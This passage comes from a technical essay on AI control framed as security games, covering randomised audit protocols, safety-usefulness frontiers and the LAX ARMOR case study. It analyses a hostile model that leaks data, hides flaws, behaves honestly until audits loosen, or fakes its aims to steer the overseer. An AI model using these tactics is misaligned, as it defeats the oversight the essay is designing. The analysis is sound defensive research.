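which changes by 0.4 − *w* for each unit of *q*. If *w* is above 0.4, the even mixture is best. If *w* is below 0.4, the blue team should use protocol 1 every time, and it has no reason to randomise. With safety worth 99 times as much as usefulness, *w* reaches 0.4 when the probability of hostility is about 0.67 per cent.

A blue team that scored each protocol separately would discard protocol 2, because its worst-case safety is no better than protocol 1's and its usefulness is much lower. Without protocol 2, the team could never guarantee safety above 0.4.

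### The frontier of safety and usefulness

The safety-usefulness frontier gives the greatest usefulness the blue team can achieve at each level of guaranteed safety. In the example, it is a straight line from safety 0.4 and usefulness 0.9 (protocol 1 alone) to safety 0.7 and usefulness 0.7 (the even mixture). With more protocols, it can have several straight pieces, but if the blue team can randomise, the frontier is always concave, meaning it never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

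To prove this, write $G(x)=\min_y S(x,y)$ for the guaranteed safety of a protocol. Suppose the blue team uses *x* with probability $\lambda$ and *x*′ otherwise. Then

$$G(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x')\ \ge\ \lambda G(x)+(1-\lambda)G(x').$$

The right-hand side is the average safety if the model could choose its attack separately for *x* and for *x*′. But the draw is secret, so the model has to choose one attack for both, which can't hurt the blue team. The mixture's safety is therefore at least the average of the two protocols' safety, and its usefulness is exactly the average of theirs, so the frontier lies on or above the line between the two points. In the example, the average worst-case safety of the two protocols is 0.4, while the even mixture's worst-case safety is 0.7.

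Without randomisation, the frontier can be non-concave. Suppose a blue team has three deterministic protocols, with (safety, usefulness) scores of (0.4, 0.9), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.7). None of them is better than another on both measures. With weight *w* on safety, the middle protocol scores 0.8 − 0.3*w*. This is below the third protocol's 0.7 if *w* is above one third, and below the first protocol's 0.9 − 0.5*w* if *w* is below one half. The middle protocol is therefore not optimal for any *w*, so a blue team that searched by varying *w* would never find it.

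*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the general result for learning systems with several reward functions and no opponent. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves one reward without lowering another. Maximising weighted sums of the rewards, with positive weights, can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies can be randomised, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic.

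Weights are still a clumsy way to choose a point on a straight stretch of the frontier because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, all the points on it share the same weight. In the example, every mixture from the even one to protocol 1 alone scores 0.70 at *w* = 0.4, and a slightly different weight selects one end or the other. A blue team that wants safety of 0.55 should therefore maximise usefulness subject to safety being at least 0.55. It would then use protocol 1 three times out of four and get usefulness of 0.8. Qiu and colleagues recommend another method, Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable value of each aim. With equal weights, the blue team would use protocol 1 with probability 0.7 and get safety of 0.58 and usefulness of 0.78, each 0.12 below its maximum.

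The mixtures can be simple. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that with *K* objectives, an optimal mixture needs at most *K* deterministic policies. If safety against each kind of attack counts as one objective and usefulness as another, a blue team facing ten kinds of attack needs at most eleven deterministic protocols, however many it has to choose from.

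### Which other games reduce in the same way

Suppose the model's payoff is a negative multiple of the blue team's, plus any term that depends only on the protocol:

$$u_M(x,y)=-c\,u_B(x,y)+g(x),\qquad c>0.$$

The protocol is already fixed when the model chooses its reply, so $g(x)$ is fixed too. The reply that maximizes the model's payoff therefore minimizes the blue team's, and the blue team's best commitment is its maximin strategy. The honest-or-hostile game meets this condition with $c=1/w$ and $g(x)=(1-w)U(x)/w$. The blue team doesn't need to know $c$ or $g$. How the model breaks ties doesn't matter either, because all of its best replies give the blue team the same payoff.

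The term $g(x)$ allows the two sides to have some common interests. Suppose *w* = 0.3, the model is going to leak data, and the blue team switches from protocol 1 to protocol 2. The blue team's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.65, because it loses more in usefulness than it gains in safety. The hostile model also does worse, because the leak is now certain to fail. The blue team can still solve the game as if it were zero-sum.

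Game theorists call a game strictly competitive if a change of mixed strategies can never help both sides or hurt both. Robert Aumann stated in 1961 that such games are equivalent to zero-sum games. According to Heyman and Gupta's *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019), this claim was often repeated without a formal proof until Adler and colleagues supplied one in 2009. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) still calls it a folk theorem. The honest-or-hostile game belongs to a wider class. If the hostile model's payoff is rescaled to −*wS*, the two payoffs add up to (1 − *w*)*U*, which may vary with the protocol but not with the attack. Heyman and Gupta report that Isaacson and Millham studied such "row-constant games" in 1980 and showed that the zero-sum game built from the row player's payoffs gives the Nash strategies.

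The condition on $u_M$ is sufficient but not necessary. Leonardos and Melolidakis show that the leader's best commitment is worth exactly the maximin payoff whenever each of the follower's best replies is also the worst reply for the leader. It is enough for this to hold at one commitment, as long as no other gives the leader more.

### Why simultaneous play allows more

If both sides choose at the same time, the list of harmless terms is longer. Start from a zero-sum game in which the blue team gets $Z(i,j)$ and the model gets $-Z(i,j)$. Rescale both payoffs with positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and add to each side's payoff a term that depends only on what the other side does:

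$$u_B(i,j)=\alpha Z(i,j)+r(j),\qquad u_M(i,j)=-\beta Z(i,j)+s(i).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, each side takes the other's strategy as given, so $r(j)$ adds the same amount to the payoff of each of the blue team's options, and $s(i)$ does the same for the model's options. Neither term changes a best response, so the Nash equilibria are those of the original zero-sum game. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) calls such terms "non-strategic".

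When the blue team commits first, $s(i)$ is still harmless, because the model still takes the protocol as given. But the blue team's commitment now influences the model's action, so the blue team has a reason to steer the model towards actions with a high $r(j)$.

The two-by-two game in which the blue team either audited a task or left it unchecked contains such a term, because honest work raised the blue team's payoff by two units whether it audited or not. Without those two units, the only Nash equilibrium is still an unaudited task and a cheating model, which gives the blue team 1. But the payoff from its best commitment falls from 2.5 to 1, so the whole gain from commitment came from that term. In a similar example from Leonardos and Melolidakis, subtracting 8 from the leader's payoffs in one of the follower's columns leaves the Nash equilibrium and its payoff of 3 unchanged, but cuts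 the value of the best commitment from 9⅓ to 3.

*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) defines a class of games that players can treat as zero-sum when they move simultaneously. A game is strategically zero-sum if there is a zero-sum game in which each side ranks its own mixed strategies as it does in the original, for every strategy the other side might play. Every game built with the two formulas above meets this definition. Heyman and Gupta credit Moulin and Vial with the result that, apart from degenerate cases, no other games do.

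Moulin and Vial also characterised strategically zero-sum games by the fact that no correlated equilibrium can improve on a Nash equilibrium in which both sides use all their actions with positive probability. Commitment, however, often can improve on such an equilibrium. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, in a game without accidental ties, a leader always gains by committing if its strategy in such an equilibrium isn't a maximin strategy. A blue team that commits should therefore not rely on its game being strategically zero-sum.

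Dritsoula and colleagues note that their results still hold if the defender's loss from an attack differs from the attacker's gain, because the difference has "no strategic effect". That is correct for the simultaneous game they analyse, but the difference depends only on the attack, so a defender who committed to a rule in advance would have to take it into account.

### A hostile model that works while it waits

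The reduction assumes that the blue team gets useful work only from an honest model. But a hostile model may have to do good work to avoid suspicion. If it works exactly as well as an honest model would, whichever attack it is planning, the blue team's expected payoff becomes $haS+bU$. The extra usefulness depends only on the protocol, so the game still reduces to a zero-sum one, with

$$w=\frac{ha}{ha+b}.$$

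With a 1 per cent chance of hostility and safety worth 99 times as much as usefulness, *w* falls only from 0.5 to 0.497.

The reduction fails if the amount of useful work depends on the attack. Suppose a model that hides a flaw has to deliver otherwise good code, which adds 0.1 to the blue team's payoff under either protocol, while a model that leaks data adds nothing. Let *w* be 0.3. Without the extra 0.1, the blue team should always use protocol 1, for a score of 0.75. With it, the blue team does better by using protocol 1 slightly less than half the time. The model's best response is then to hide a flaw, which gives a score close to 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.80. Protocol 1 would still be the blue team's Nash strategy, since it is better than protocol 2 against either attack.

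A blue team that ignores a hostile model's useful work therefore misses an opportunity, but as long as that work has positive value, the team's true payoff is at least as high as the one it calculated.

Waiting matters more if good work leads to a looser protocol. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyses how an agent of uncertain motives gains trust by performing useful services, and when it benefits from exploiting that trust. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which studies delegation to AI systems, draws on research dating back to 1982, in which uncertainty about a player's type can give that player a reason to imitate another type. Suppose a blue team audits the first ten tasks and then only one task in ten. A hostile model that knows this rule can do the first ten tasks honestly and attack afterwards. If a hostile model is certain to do this, ten clean audits do not change the probability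 that the model is hostile.

The reduction can handle this if *x* stands for the whole rule, including how it relaxes, and *y* for the whole plan, including when to attack. It would give a wrong answer if the blue team calculated *S* one task at a time and assumed that a good record had made the model safer.

### An honest model that makes harmful mistakes

An honest model can also do damage by mistake, for example by deleting the wrong files. The amount of damage depends on the protocol but not on any hostile plan, so the blue team can subtract the expected damage from $U(x)$. The game remains zero-sum, though the best odds may change. Suppose the expected damage is 0.2 under protocol 1 and zero under protocol 2. The usefulness of protocol 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and the even mixture becomes worthwhile at *w* = 0.25 instead of 0.4. A blue team that considered only sabotage would use protocol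 2 too rarely at weights between these two values.

The assumption that *U* doesn't depend on the attack can fail if honest and hostile models share their work. If a hostile copy plants a bug that makes an honest copy's code fail, the attack reduces usefulness as well as safety. A hostile model that cares only about *S* would ignore this side effect, so the attack that is worst for safety may not be the worst for the blue team overall. The blue team then has to solve a general-sum game, or plan for the worst attack on its combined payoff and accept that it may be too cautious.

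### A model with aims of its own

Many conceivable models would want something other than to do as much harm as possible. Some such aims make no difference. If a model simply values computing time, and the protocol gives it the same amount whatever it does, the value of that time is part of $g(x)$. Aims that favour particular attacks do matter. Korzhyk and colleagues mention the propaganda value of a target, which can attract a terrorist without having much effect on the defender. (A model that fears a penalty is another case, which the section on arms-control inspection covers.)

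Suppose a hidden flaw gives the model a private advantage worth 0.12 on the safety scale, in addition to any harm the flaw does. The flaw is then the model's best option as long as the blue team uses protocol 1 less than 60 per cent of the time. If the team uses it just under 60 per cent of the time, safety against the flaw is almost 0.76 and usefulness almost 0.74, so at *w* = 0.5 the blue team scores nearly 0.75. If the blue team is wrong and the model's payoff depends only on harm, the model leaks data instead, and the score is about 0.69. The even mixture, which is the maximin strategy here, scores 0.70 in both cases.

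Hostile models may also differ in the harm they seek. Dritsoula and colleagues warn that two or more types of strategic attacker would make it impossible to write their game as a single payoff table. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) treats such a case, in which the defender has a probability for each type and each type gains what the defender loses. For a blue team that commits first, this remains a maximin problem with a separate worst case for each type:

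$$\max_x\Big[\sum_k h_k\min_y S_k(x,y)+h_0U(x)\Big],$$

where $h_k$ is the probability of hostile type *k*, with its stakes included, and $h_0$ is the corresponding number for an honest model. One table covering three types with ten attacks each would need a column for every combination, 1,000 in all, but the linear program needs only 30 conditions on safety.

A blue team could try to learn the model's aims from its behaviour, but the model could behave as if it had different aims. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan et al., 2020) analyses a follower who does this. In its basic example, the leader gets 1 if it plays the first row and the follower plays the first column, and 0 otherwise. The follower gets 1 from the first column if the leader plays the second row, and 0 if the leader plays the first. The second column always gives the follower a fixed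 amount, say 0.1. A leader who knows these payoffs plays the first row with probability 0.9, which is just low enough to keep the follower in the first column. The leader gets 0.9 and the follower 0.1. But if the follower consistently acts as if the second column were worth 0.99, the leader learns to play the first row with probability only 0.01. The follower's true payoff is then 0.99, and the leader's is 0.01.

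Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower that fakes its payoffs can steer the leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, but to no outcome that gives it less. They also show that the follower can efficiently compute which false payoffs serve it best. A blue team can therefore count on only its maximin payoff if all its evidence about a model's aims comes from behaviour the model could have faked.

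## Police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport: computing the best commitment

A blue team whose model has aims of its own faces much the same problem as police guarding an airport. Attackers have their own goals, which aren't simply to hurt the police as much as possible, and the police can't ask them what those goals are. In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began to place vehicle checkpoints with the help of a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). Researchers at the University of Southern California and their collaborators built the program, which treats the problem as a game in which the police commit first. From November 2007 it also assigned dog units to terminals.

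The police had too few officers to watch every road into the airport, and their old schedule was easy to predict. According to Security Management's *Software Randomizes Airport Patrols* (2008), they often moved checkpoints in a regular pattern from week to week. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes a single checkpoint that stayed in place all day. Its locations followed a fixed, repeating sequence that did not depend on which targets mattered most. Anyone who worked out the sequence could tell from the date which roads would have no checkpoint.

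ARMOR sets up a separate game for each time slot. The police choose which roads get a checkpoint, and an attacker chooses a road or decides not to attack. The payoffs depend on the attacker's capability, the damage the attacker could do by that road, and the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker, which is lower in heavy traffic. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, note that the game isn't zero-sum, because even an attacker who is caught may gain from the publicity.

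The program computes the best odds, draws from them at random and shows the result as a schedule. In one illustration, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, two of which are much more important than the third. A likely solution is to guard the two important roads together 70 per cent of the time and each of the other two pairs 15 per cent.

Officers can override the schedule by requiring or forbidding a checkpoint. If they forbid the third road in the illustration, all the probability shifts to one pair, and the schedule becomes deterministic. ARMOR therefore warns officers when an override conflicts strongly with the computed odds. A blue team whose reviewers can skip inconvenient audits needs a similar safeguard. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) reports that under random selection, officers lost much of their discretion over which cars to search, and airport employees,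 who were not used to searches, faced more of them.

### One linear program for each reply

In a general-sum game, a tiny change in the leader's odds can change the follower's best reply and make the leader's payoff jump. In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that gets round this by fixing the reply first:

1. Pick one of the follower's possible replies, *j*.
2. Find the leader's best odds among those that make *j* a best response.
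3. Do the same for every other reply, and keep the solution that gives the leader most.

Step 2 is a linear program:

$$\text{maximise }\sum_i x_i\,u_B(i,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i\,u_M(i,j)\ \ge\ \sum_i x_i\,u_M(i,k)\ \text{ for every } k,$$

where the probabilities $x_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. Some of these programs have no solution, because no odds make a rational follower choose a reply that is always worse than another.

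*Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala) gives a geometric picture of the method. The follower's best responses divide the space of possible odds into regions, one for each reply. Within a region the leader's payoff changes linearly with the odds, so its maximum is at a corner. That corner often lies on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent between the two replies.

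Suppose the police have one patrol and two targets, A and B. They lose nothing if they catch the attacker.

| | Police loss if uncovered | Attacker's payoff if uncovered | Attacker's payoff if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target A** | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| **Target B** | 10 | 2 | −1 |

Let *c* be the probability that the patrol covers A, so it covers B with probability 1 − *c*. The attacker expects 4(1 − *c*) − *c* = 4 − 5*c* from attacking A, and 2*c* − (1 − *c*) = 3*c* − 1 from attacking B. A is at least as attractive as B when 4 − 5*c* ≥ 3*c* − 1, which means *c* ≤ 5/8.

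The first linear program requires A to be the attacker's best reply. It minimises the police loss 2(1 − *c*), where *c* is the probability of covering A, subject to *c* ≤ 5/8. This gives *c* = 5/8 and a loss of 0.75. The second requires B to be the best reply and minimises 10*c* subject to *c* ≥ 5/8, which gives a loss of 6.25. The police choose the first solution because its loss is lower. At *c* = 5/8 the attacker is indifferent between A and B, so this solution relies on the attacker choosing A. Lowering *c* to 0.62 makes A strictly better for the attacker and raises the police loss only to 0.76.

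The solution leaves B, the more valuable target, unguarded most of the time. The attacker prefers A, so the police protect A as heavily as they can without driving the attacker to B. If they had to use a fixed schedule, they would always guard B and lose 2.

The method solves only one linear program per reply, so it finds the best commitment in polynomial time. Finding the best Nash equilibrium for a given player is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Letchford and colleagues add that we can't expect to find the best commitment with anything easier than linear programming, because zero-sum games are a special case and solving them is equivalent to linear programming.

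*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) merged the separate programs into one. In tests with 50 actions per side, the merged program was faster on every family of games except random zero-sum ones. Preliminary tests suggested it would do worse on larger games, perhaps because it needs more memory.

### What the attacker's payoffs are worth

A police force that knew nothing about the attacker's preferences could use its maximin strategy, which makes its expected loss the same at both targets. Setting 2(1 − *c*) = 10*c* gives *c* = 1/6 and a loss of 1.67, whatever the attacker wants. Knowing the attacker's payoffs lowers the loss by 0.92, to 0.75.

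But if the police are wrong and the attacker wants whatever outcome is worst for them, he will attack B when they cover A with probability 5/8, and their expected loss will be 6.25. That is 4.58 more than they would lose with the maximin strategy, and about five times what they would have gained over maximin if they had been right.

Even a small error in the estimated payoffs can lead to a large loss. If an uncovered B is worth 2.5 to the attacker instead of 2, then at *c* = 5/8 the attacker expects about 1.19 from B and 0.88 from A. The attacker chooses B, and the police again lose 6.25. The best commitment often lies on the border between two replies, where even a tiny error can change which one the attacker chooses.

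The police can allow for error in their estimate of B's value to the attacker by accepting a slightly larger loss. If they cover A half the time, they lose 1 instead of 0.75, but the attacker prefers A as long as an uncovered B is worth less than 4, twice the police's estimate. This margin doesn't protect them if they are wrong about what the attacker wants. They would still lose 5 to an attacker who wanted the worst outcome for them.

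The leader could also learn the border by experiment. In the two-target game, the police could cover A half the time and see which target the attacker chooses, then try 3/4 if the attacker chose A or 1/4 if the attacker chose B, and so on. Each trial halves the remaining range, so ten trials would locate the border to within a thousandth. Letchford and colleagues extend this idea to games with many actions. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of leader actions and the square of the number of replies, provided no reply's region is tiny.

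Such experiments are harmful when each one is a real attack, and at *c* = 3/4 the police would lose 7.5. They also assume that the follower doesn't plan ahead or that each round has a new follower. An untrusted model that predicts the blue team will learn from its choices could make misleading ones, as in the work by Birmpas and colleagues on faked payoffs.

### Several types of attacker

The airport police couldn't describe all attackers with one set of payoffs. A well-financed terrorist group could do far more damage than an amateur, and smugglers have different aims. ARMOR therefore uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the follower belongs to one of several types. The leader knows each type's payoffs and probability, but not which type it faces. Each type knows the probabilities with which the leader chooses its actions, and picks its own best response.

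Suppose the attacker in the two-target game has the payoffs in the table with probability 1 − *r*, and wants the worst outcome for the police with probability *r*. For any *c* between 1/6 and 5/8, the first type attacks A and the second attacks B. The expected loss is

$$(1-r)\cdot 2(1-c)+r\cdot 10c\ =\ 2(1-r)-(2-12r)\,c.$$

If *r* is below 1/6, the loss falls as *c* rises, so the police should raise *c* to 5/8. With *r* = 0.1, for instance, this commitment gives an expected loss of 1.3. If *r* is above 1/6, they should lower *c* to its maximin value. A blue team in this position could act on its theory of the model's aims only if it was more than five-sixths sure that the theory was right.

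With two types and two targets, there are four combinations of replies. One is impossible, because no odds make the first type attack B while the second attacks A. In general, *n* types with *k* replies each have $k^n$ combinations. The older method uses the Harsanyi transformation to merge the types into one follower, whose replies are these combinations, and then solves a linear program for each reply. Four types with eight replies each would require 4,096 programs.

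Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the Bayesian problem is NP-hard. A short argument shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a map of towns, some of which are joined by roads, and ask whether there are *k* towns with no road between any two of them. This question, known as the independent set problem, is NP-hard. Now turn it into a game in which the leader spreads its probability over the towns and all follower types are equally likely:

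- For each town there is a type that does the leader a favour worth 1 if the town gets a probability of at least 1/*k*.
- For each road there is a type that does the leader harm worth 1 if the two towns at its ends together get more than 1/*k*.

The leader has enough probability to earn at most *k* favours. To earn all *k*, it must give exactly 1/*k* to each of *k* towns, and it avoids all harm only if no road joins any two of them. A fast way to find the best commitment would therefore also determine whether the map has *k* such towns.

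Here the leader wants to steer some types towards particular replies, but the odds that work for one type may steer another the wrong way. Several hostile types did not cause this problem in the zero-sum case, where the leader only had to guard against each type's worst attack. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that no fast algorithm can guarantee even a good approximation in general, unless all problems in this family have fast solutions.

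A problem can be hard in the worst case and still be manageable at an airport. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, introduced the algorithm that ARMOR first used, the Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver, or DOBSS. It avoids listing combinations by giving each type its own set of yes-or-no variables. Let $p_l$ be the probability of type *l*, and let $q^l_j$ be 1 if that type chooses reply *j* and 0 otherwise. DOBSS then solves

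$$\text{maximise }\sum_l p_l\sum_{i,j} x_i\,q^l_j\,u^l_B(i,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\ \le\ a_l-\sum_i x_i\,u^l_M(i,j)\ \le\ M(1-q^l_j)\ \text{ for every } l \text{ and } j,$$

where each type chooses exactly one reply and *M* is a very large number. The left-hand inequality makes $a_l$ at least as large as the type's payoff from any reply. If $q^l_j$ is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so $a_l$ must equal the payoff from reply *j*, which is then a best response. If $q^l_j$ is 0, the right-hand side is so large that it has no effect.

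The products $x_iq^l_j$ are not linear, but DOBSS replaces each with a new variable and a few extra conditions. This turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Standard software solves such programs by trying values for the yes-or-no variables and abandoning any line of search that can't beat the best solution so far. Four types with eight replies each need only 32 yes-or-no variables, but the running time can still grow exponentially with the number of types. Later exact solvers reduce the search by first solving the game for small groups of types and using the results to rule out combinations.

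The largest game at the airport was for the dog patrols, with 784 police actions and 8 replies for each attacker type. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that DOBSS solved it for four types within 80 seconds in tests. The older method could handle only two types within the 20-minute limit.

### Probabilities for targets instead of patrol plans

DOBSS still lists every combination of patrols the police could send out. With 15 targets and five patrols there are 3,003 combinations, although the payoffs depend only on whether a patrol covers the target that the attacker chooses. The police can therefore work with one coverage probability per target, as in the three-task audit game. If $c_t$ is the coverage of target *t*, the defender's expected payoff from an attack there is

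$$c_t\,U^{\text{covered}}_t+(1-c_t)\,U^{\text{uncovered}}_t,$$

and the attacker's has the same form. Fifteen probabilities then replace the 3,003 combinations.

*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes a solver of this kind, ERASER-C, and compares its speed with that of the two older methods. The times are averages in seconds over 30 randomly generated games.

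| Test game | ERASER-C | DOBSS | Multiple linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 targets, 1 patrol, 1 attacker type** | 0.673 | 13.84 | 4.89 |
| **15 targets, 5 patrols, 1 attacker type** | 0.044 | 11.74 | 3.06 |
| **10 targets, 1 patrol, 4 attacker types** | 0.244 | 0.524 | 5,138 |

DOBSS is slower than the multiple linear programs with one attacker type and becomes faster only as the number of types grows. The coverage method is fastest throughout, and its running time barely changes as the number of patrols grows.

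When each patrol covers a bundle of targets, the shortcut can produce coverage that no set of patrols can achieve. Suppose a single patrol can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3. It can't cover targets 1 and 3 half the time each and leave target 2 uncovered, because both bundles include target 2. ERASER-C handles this by adding a probability for each permitted bundle and requiring each target's coverage to equal the total probability of the bundles that include it. A blue team whose audits come in bundles could do the same.

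### More followers, payments and longer games

With three or more players, finding the best randomised commitment is NP-hard even when the leader knows everyone's payoffs. If the leader can also send each follower a private recommendation, the problem is solvable in polynomial time, as it is with two players. Conitzer and Korzhyk give the example of a wildlife refuge whose manager wants a lion to come out into one of two open areas. The lion avoids people and has a safe hiding place, and a photographer will go out only if the chance of finding the lion is more than 50%.

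If the manager always went to the first area, the lion would prefer the second, but the photographer would follow it there, so the lion would hide instead. The manager's best commitment is to flip a coin to choose an area, privately tell the lion to go to the other one, and tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion and the photographer both do best by following this advice. A single linear program finds such commitments for any number of followers, in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

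Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider a leader who commits to odds and also promises to pay the follower if a certain outcome occurs. With one follower of known type, the best commitment can still be found by solving one linear program per reply, but the problem is again NP-hard if the follower has several possible types. They give an example in which the leader can get a positive payoff only by combining randomisation with a payment.

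Games with several steps raise a different problem, because the leader can use its later choices to reward or punish the follower's earlier ones. Suppose an untrusted model does a first task, on which cheating gives the model 0.5 and honest work gives the blue team 2. The blue team then learns whether the model cheated and assigns a second task. A routine task gives the blue team 3 and the model 0, while an interesting one gives the blue team 2 and the model 1.

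If the blue team decides step by step, it always assigns the routine task, so the model cheats first and the blue team gets 3. If it commits to assigning the interesting task after honest work and the routine one otherwise, the model works honestly and the blue team gets 4. It gets 4.5 by promising the interesting task after honest work with probability one half, which is just enough to make honest work as good for the model as cheating. Making the best choice at each step therefore doesn't produce the best plan, and the number of complete plans grows very quickly with the length of the game.

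Stochastic games extend this to situations that change from step to step, depending on chance and the players' actions. In *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012) analysed how hard it is to compute optimal commitments in these games, and the value of being able to commit or to correlate actions. They also adapted QPACE, an earlier algorithm for correlated equilibria, to compute these commitments.

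### What the airport's record can show

After a six-month trial of ARMOR, the head of the airport police, James Butts, called it very successful and said the force would move to regular use, according to USC's Viterbi engineering school. Jain and colleagues report that officers could change the schedules but chose not to. The officers objected to an early version that planned the dog patrols in too much detail, and preferred one that left them some freedom to react to events.

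By January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. They recorded 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before the system started. In January 2009 alone, they found firearms on seven occasions, once finding 16 handguns and several rifles in a single vehicle. But the number of checkpoints also varied because, according to Taylor and colleagues, a larger security budget had allowed the police to run several at once instead of one. More checkpoints would have found more weapons and drugs even on a predictable schedule. The totals are also weak evidence about terrorism, since people carrying drugs through a checkpoint had probably not studied the odds of meeting one.

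The system's deterrent effect is largely unobservable, because measuring it would require knowing how many attacks would have happened without it. A controlled trial would mean switching the system on and off, which Taylor and colleagues call impractical at best and unethical at worst. Jain and colleagues add that attackers would respond differently to a schedule that kept changing during a trial than to one they expected to last.

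The researchers therefore relied heavily on simulations. In four games based on the airport's dog patrols, three units placed with ARMOR's odds gave the police an average payoff of 1.11, while six units placed uniformly at random gave −1.47. If the model is right, this is strong evidence that weighting the odds matters. But the simulations don't test the model itself, because the simulated attackers had exactly the payoffs that the program assumed. Security experts supplied those payoffs, and they had to estimate what terrorists value.

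When Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, the best odds didn't change with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. The same change in the two-target game also leaves the best commitment at 5/8, because the border between the attacker's replies depends only on the attacker's payoffs. Their result offers limited reassurance, since errors in the attacker's payoffs are more dangerous. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary changes in payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

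Experts spoke well of ARMOR, but not all of them were independent. Butts said that it "makes travelers safer". Erroll Southers, an assistant chief of the airport police, told a congressional committee that it had helped to make the airport safer, but he was also associate director of the research centre that funded it. Taylor and colleagues cite a study by outside experts from Israel that judged ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences.

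They also suggest having security experts plan or simulate attacks on the airport, but note that live exercises are expensive and can endanger the officers involved. Laboratory games with human attackers, described in a later section, are a safer substitute. A blue team overseeing an AI model can run simulated attacks much more easily. It would still have to guess the real model's goals, and a test attacker with the wrong goals could make a commitment like 5/8 look safe.

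## Air marshals: when the attacker may not have watched

ARMOR computed its odds for Los Angeles airport on the assumption that the attacker has learned them. That is plausible for a checkpoint, which anyone can watch from the road, but less so for the US Federal Air Marshals, armed officers who travel on commercial flights. A program called IRIS plans their schedules with a similar leader-follower model. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker may skip surveillance if it is costly, the officers work undercover and no insider can help.

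An attacker who hasn't watched the defender is in effect choosing at the same time, so the defender should look for a Nash equilibrium instead of a best commitment. The two can differ, as in the two-by-two game, where the best commitment was an even mix of the rows but the Nash strategy was to always play the first row. A blue team is similarly unsure which to use if it can't tell whether its model has seen the audit policy.

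### The same odds in both cases

In many security games the defender doesn't have to settle this question. Korzhyk and colleagues define a security game as one in which the attacker strikes one target, and covering that target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The payoffs are otherwise unrestricted, so the game need not be zero-sum or even strategically zero-sum.

They first proved that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies, the ones that minimize the attacker's best attainable payoff. Let $a_i$ be the probability that the attacker strikes target *i*, and $c_i$ the probability that the defender covers it. If the attacker strikes target *i*, having covered it raises the defender's payoff by $\Delta^B_i$ and lowers the attacker's by $\Delta^M_i$. For given attack probabilities, coverage affects the defender's payoff only through the sum $\sum_i a_ic_i\Delta^B_i$.

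Now make the game zero-sum by giving the defender the attacker's payoffs with the sign reversed, and change the attack odds to

$$\bar a_i=\lambda\,a_i\,\frac{\Delta^B_i}{\Delta^M_i},$$

where $\lambda$ makes them add up to one. The relevant sum becomes $\sum_i\bar a_ic_i\Delta^M_i$, which is $\lambda$ times the old one, so the defender ranks all its coverage plans as before. The attacker's payoffs are the same as before and the new odds use the same targets, so the attacker is still giving a best response. Every Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore matches one of the zero-sum game with the same coverage, and the reverse also holds. In a zero-sum game, Nash and minimax strategies coincide.

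The mapping also shows that Nash equilibria in security games are interchangeable, meaning that any Nash strategy of the defender forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy of the attacker. The two sides therefore can't fail to coordinate by playing their parts of different equilibria, as they can in many other games. The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but the defender's may vary with the attacker's choice.

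If the defender can drop any part of a patrol schedule, every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a minimax strategy, and so a Nash strategy. Suppose a best commitment gave the attacker more than the minimax level. The defender could instead start from a minimax plan and remove a little coverage from the targets the attacker liked best under the old commitment, until each was worth slightly more to the attacker than the minimax level. The attacker would still choose one of those targets, but each would have more coverage than before. The defender would therefore do better than under the old commitment, so that commitment could not have been best.

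The airport police meet this condition, because each checkpoint or dog unit covers a single target. In the example with targets A and B, the best commitment was to cover A with probability 5/8. It makes both targets worth 0.875 to the attacker, which is the minimax level, so the police should use the same odds if the attacker hasn't watched. Their loss does change. In the Nash equilibrium the attacker strikes A with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6, and the police lose

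$$\tfrac56\times0.75+\tfrac16\times6.25\approx1.67,$$

compared with about 0.75 against an attacker who knows the odds. No other coverage would do better against the uninformed attacker, but the police would rather have the attacker know the odds. A blue team in this position should publish its audit probabilities.

### Minimax against maximin

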